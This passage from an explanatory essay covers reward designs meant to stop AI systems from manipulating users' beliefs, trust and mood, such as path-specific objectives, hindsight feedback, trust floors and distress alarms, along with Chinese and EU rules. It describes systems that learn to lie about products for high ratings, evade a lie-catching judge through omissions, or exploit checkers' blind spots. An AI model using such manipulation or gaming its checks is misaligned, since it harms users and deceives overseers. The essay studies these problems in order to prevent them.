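Farquhar and colleagues divide the system's surroundings into two parts. The *delicate* part is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence; a person's political beliefs might be an example. Everything else is *robust*. Let a be the system's action and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. Z_a is the course the delicate part takes after a, and Z_ā the course it takes after ā. If U is the total reward, then

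ordinary objective: U(a, Z_a),

path-specific objective: U(a, Z_ā).

In both cases the system picks the action with the highest expected total, assuming some policy for its later actions. The path-specific objective still counts the action's effects on the robust part, but in the calculation the delicate part follows its default course whatever the system does.

In the paper's example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The robot earns these points:

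| | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short way | 0 (blocked) | 10 |
| Push the person | 0 (the person falls in) | 0 |

An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, earning 10 points. If the person's position is classed as delicate, the calculation assumes the person stays on the path even after a push. The short way is then worth nothing, so the robot goes the long way for 1 point. In a case this simple, a designer could just penalize pushing. The method is meant for cases where nobody can list the bad outcomes in advance.

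The objective works well when applied to Bob in his natural state. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points now and doesn't raise later scores, because the calculation uses the scores Bob would give if he had never changed. The objective also improves on scoring everything by the person's initial preferences. That approach left the cooking robot with a reason to stop its partner from developing a taste for onions, since the partner's tastes still affected what they delivered. This objective uses the partner's default tastes both to score outcomes and to predict the partner's behaviour.

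Under this objective, the calculation assumes that trust follows the same course whatever the system does, so a reward for trust becomes a constant and the designer might as well delete it. The table-clearing robot would no longer have a reason to drop bottles on purpose, but a capable robot would also gain nothing by moving the bottles first to earn trust honestly.

### What the designer has to know

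The designer has to decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, which is an ethical choice, and then measure them at least partly. The method also requires a diagram of what affects what, and a prediction of how the delicate parts would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make that prediction: simulate a policy the designer trusts, use a rule for how those parts usually change, or hold them fixed. If the prediction depends on the system's choice of action, the incentive to manipulate returns.

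Experiments alone can't supply the answer beyond a single step, because the calculation combines what happens after one action with the state of mind the person would have had after another, and no real person goes through both. A simulator can run both, so the method suits simulated users better than real ones, but the simulator's accuracy then limits the accuracy of the result.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selection among 20 recommenders had made users' interests drift. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. When they scored the recommenders as if interests had followed a default course, interests drifted less and accuracy fell very little. The change added less than 15% to training time.

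Interests still drifted, because in this simulation people become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations shifted interests somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifted them more because it showed the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but they have no general way to prove stability.

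Bob's case shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. He prefers conspiracy theories to inaction, so the system shows him one, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist. The same choice recurs at the next step. The system is never rewarded for keeping him a conspiracy theorist, but he remains one for as long as he uses it.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

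Another proposal keeps the person's judgement in the reward but changes when the person gives it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. In *hindsight feedback*, the rater sees the consequences before rating the advice. A language model simulates these consequences so nobody has to live through them.

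Their main test was a shopping assistant. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three options or buy nothing. Only the assistant can see the full list of features. The researchers measured the actual benefit to the user as follows:

- 0 if the user buys nothing,
- −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature,
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid.

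Suppose the assistant falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the user is 90% sure that this is true. The user expects a benefit of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

and will probably rate the advice highly. The actual benefit is −1. A rater who learns that the television lacks the feature has no reason to reward the false claim.

Llama 3.1 70B played the users and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained smaller models on its choices between pairs of conversations, which it made either immediately or after seeing the simulated outcomes. The reward never included the measured benefit. With immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. With hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the method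 doesn't seem to need a very accurate simulator, at least for shopping.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, half of whom used each version:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
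| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation would hardly have distinguished the two assistants. The difference in benefit was large, but the purchases were imaginary, the assistants' replies were written in advance, and each of the ten shopping scenarios had a clear right answer.

### How a system could game hindsight

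The method works only if the simulator doesn't rely on the assistant's account of what happened. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant then can't influence the simulator's mistakes, though it could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

Showing raters what would have happened under the other options would also help. In the study with people, only buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. If an assistant wrongly talked someone out of a suitable television, that person would not become less satisfied when outcomes were revealed. The simulated booking assistant learned a similar tactic when a judge began to catch its lies.

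Some harm may also come after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps can misstate the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ of 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes the rater's preferences stay the same. If Bob rates the conversation after it has converted him, he approves of it, and the system receives the highest reward for converting him. Hindsight corrects false predictions about a purchase much better than it corrects a change in what someone values.

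### Using the mental state as a check

A designer can also measure trust or mood without rewarding the system for raising it. One option is to set a minimum, like the trust floor that Yu and colleagues gave their simulated car. The system then gets no reward for extra trust above the floor, but it has as much reason to manipulate as before when trust is below it. Suppose an assistant must keep trust at or above 0.6 and an update cuts its accuracy to 50%. Showing its true record would lower trust to 0.5 and break the rule, so the assistant can comply only by showing false confidence to keep trust at 0.6. It would be safer to bring in a human or pause the service when trust is low than to have the assistant restore trust by itself.

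The other option is to keep the measurement out of training and use it as an alarm. Under Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions must watch for distress in individual users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects a danger to life, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Signs of dependence trigger a reminder that the user is talking to an AI.

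An alarm has to monitor individuals or small groups, because an average can hide serious harm. If a chatbot lowers the mood of 2% of its users by 30 points out of 100 and leaves everyone else unchanged, average mood falls by only 0.6 points. The alarm must also stay separate from the reward, because a chatbot rewarded for setting off fewer alarms might learn to keep unhappy users from mentioning how they feel.

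These checks have drawbacks. If a measurement isn't used in training, it can't correct the chatbot, which may repeat a mistake until someone changes the system. Users also lose some privacy, because a service that monitors for distress has to analyse the same intimate conversations that a mood reward would use. The company then has everything it needs to use the measurement as a reward again.

### The test of emotional support

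A chatbot for emotional support is supposed to change how people feel. *RLVER* rewards its chatbot only for the simulated user's mood. If a designer treats mood as delicate, meaning that the chatbot gets no reward for influencing it, a chatbot trained this way gets the same reward for every reply. This removes its reason to comfort people along with its reason to manipulate them.

The path-specific method can be more selective, as the news site's treatment of loyalty suggests. A designer could leave mood in the reward and treat false beliefs and dependence as delicate. If the chatbot says it has booked a table at a full restaurant, the user cheers up only because of a false belief. A simulator could show the user the real result before scoring their mood, so the lie would earn no reward. This approach, which is close to hindsight feedback, works for a booking because the true result is known,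 but nobody has a comparable record of whether a friend would have accepted an apology.

Hindsight would help when comfort leads to an action the user later regrets, such as sending an angry message, but not when nobody ever has reason to question the comfort. The woman with Alzheimer's disease who is told that her dead husband will be home soon may feel better and never find out that it was a lie. Many people approved of that lie, but a designer who wants to rule out such lies can't rely on her later feelings.

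Rewarding a chatbot only for raising a user's mood to a set minimum removes some of the incentive to flatter, because the chatbot gets no further reward for making a user happier once they are no longer in acute distress. But it would still have a reason to use any method that works on people below the minimum, who are likely to be the most vulnerable. For example, it might calm a desperate gambler by agreeing that one more bet will fix everything.

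So for emotional support, the limit has to fall on the means. The chatbot may earn reward for making someone feel better, but not through false statements, hidden tactics or dependence that it has encouraged. The simplest way to include this in training is to give a reply its mood score if a checker finds no violation, and zero otherwise. Suppose an honest reply scores 60 and a deceptive one scores 90. If the checker catches the deception with probability p, honesty earns more on average when

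60 > 90(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

A checker that catches half of all deceptive replies would be good enough if it caught every kind equally often. But if it always catches false promises and always misses misleading omissions, training will favour omissions.

### Can anyone specify and check the limits?

False statements are the easiest part to check when there is a record to compare them with, such as a booking tool's output. "You did nothing wrong" is harder to check because it may be a kindness, a moral judgement or a false claim about a quarrel that the chatbot has only the user's account of. A checker could at least require the chatbot to express no more certainty than that account supports.

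It is also hard to say what a chatbot must disclose. Labeling it as an AI doesn't tell users how it was trained or what it is trying to do. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery worked about as well whether people thought it came from a human or an AI, so the label alone probably does little against it. A developer could tell some test users that the chatbot is rewarded for improving their mood, and which methods it uses. If its replies then no longer comforted them, the comfort probably depended on their not knowing. If the replies still comforted them, that would be some evidence that nothing important was hidden, though people can know they are being flattered and still enjoy it.

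Dependence takes longer to check, because a single conversation can't show whether someone has stopped calling their friends. A developer would have to assign people at random to different versions and follow them for weeks or months, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for three weeks. Other tactics are visible in a single conversation. According to Latham & Watkins, the Chinese rules require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it to hold the user back by continuing the conversation, which an inspector can test by saying goodbye. The same rules ban excessive catering to users, emotional dependency and damage to real relationships, which are much harder to judge from a transcript. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, published in a Chinese social science journal, that the rules need clearer definitions, combining a general description with listed examples,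 and that a user's mental condition should help determine who gets special protection. Listed examples would make the rules easier to check, but a system strongly rewarded for raising users' mood could still find unlisted tactics.

The law mostly regulates the service people use, not the training objective. The EU AI Act bans placing on the market, putting into service or using a system whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive methods have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how people behave (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Significant harm must also be reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Rewarding a chatbot for users' moods therefore doesn't break the ban by itself, although the reward could presumably serve as evidence of the system's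 objective. China's rules come closer to regulating the objective. The December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), barred providers from making it a "design goal" to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The final Article 10 keeps the ban but calls these "service goals", according to the Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A reward for dependence would probably violate it once the service was open to the public, but Latham & Watkins think research and internal use are likely outside the rules. It is less clear whether a reward for comforting people would violate it. The Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, interpret the rules as aimed at improper manipulation, not emotional expression itself, which would leave room for such a reward if the chatbot used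 acceptable means.
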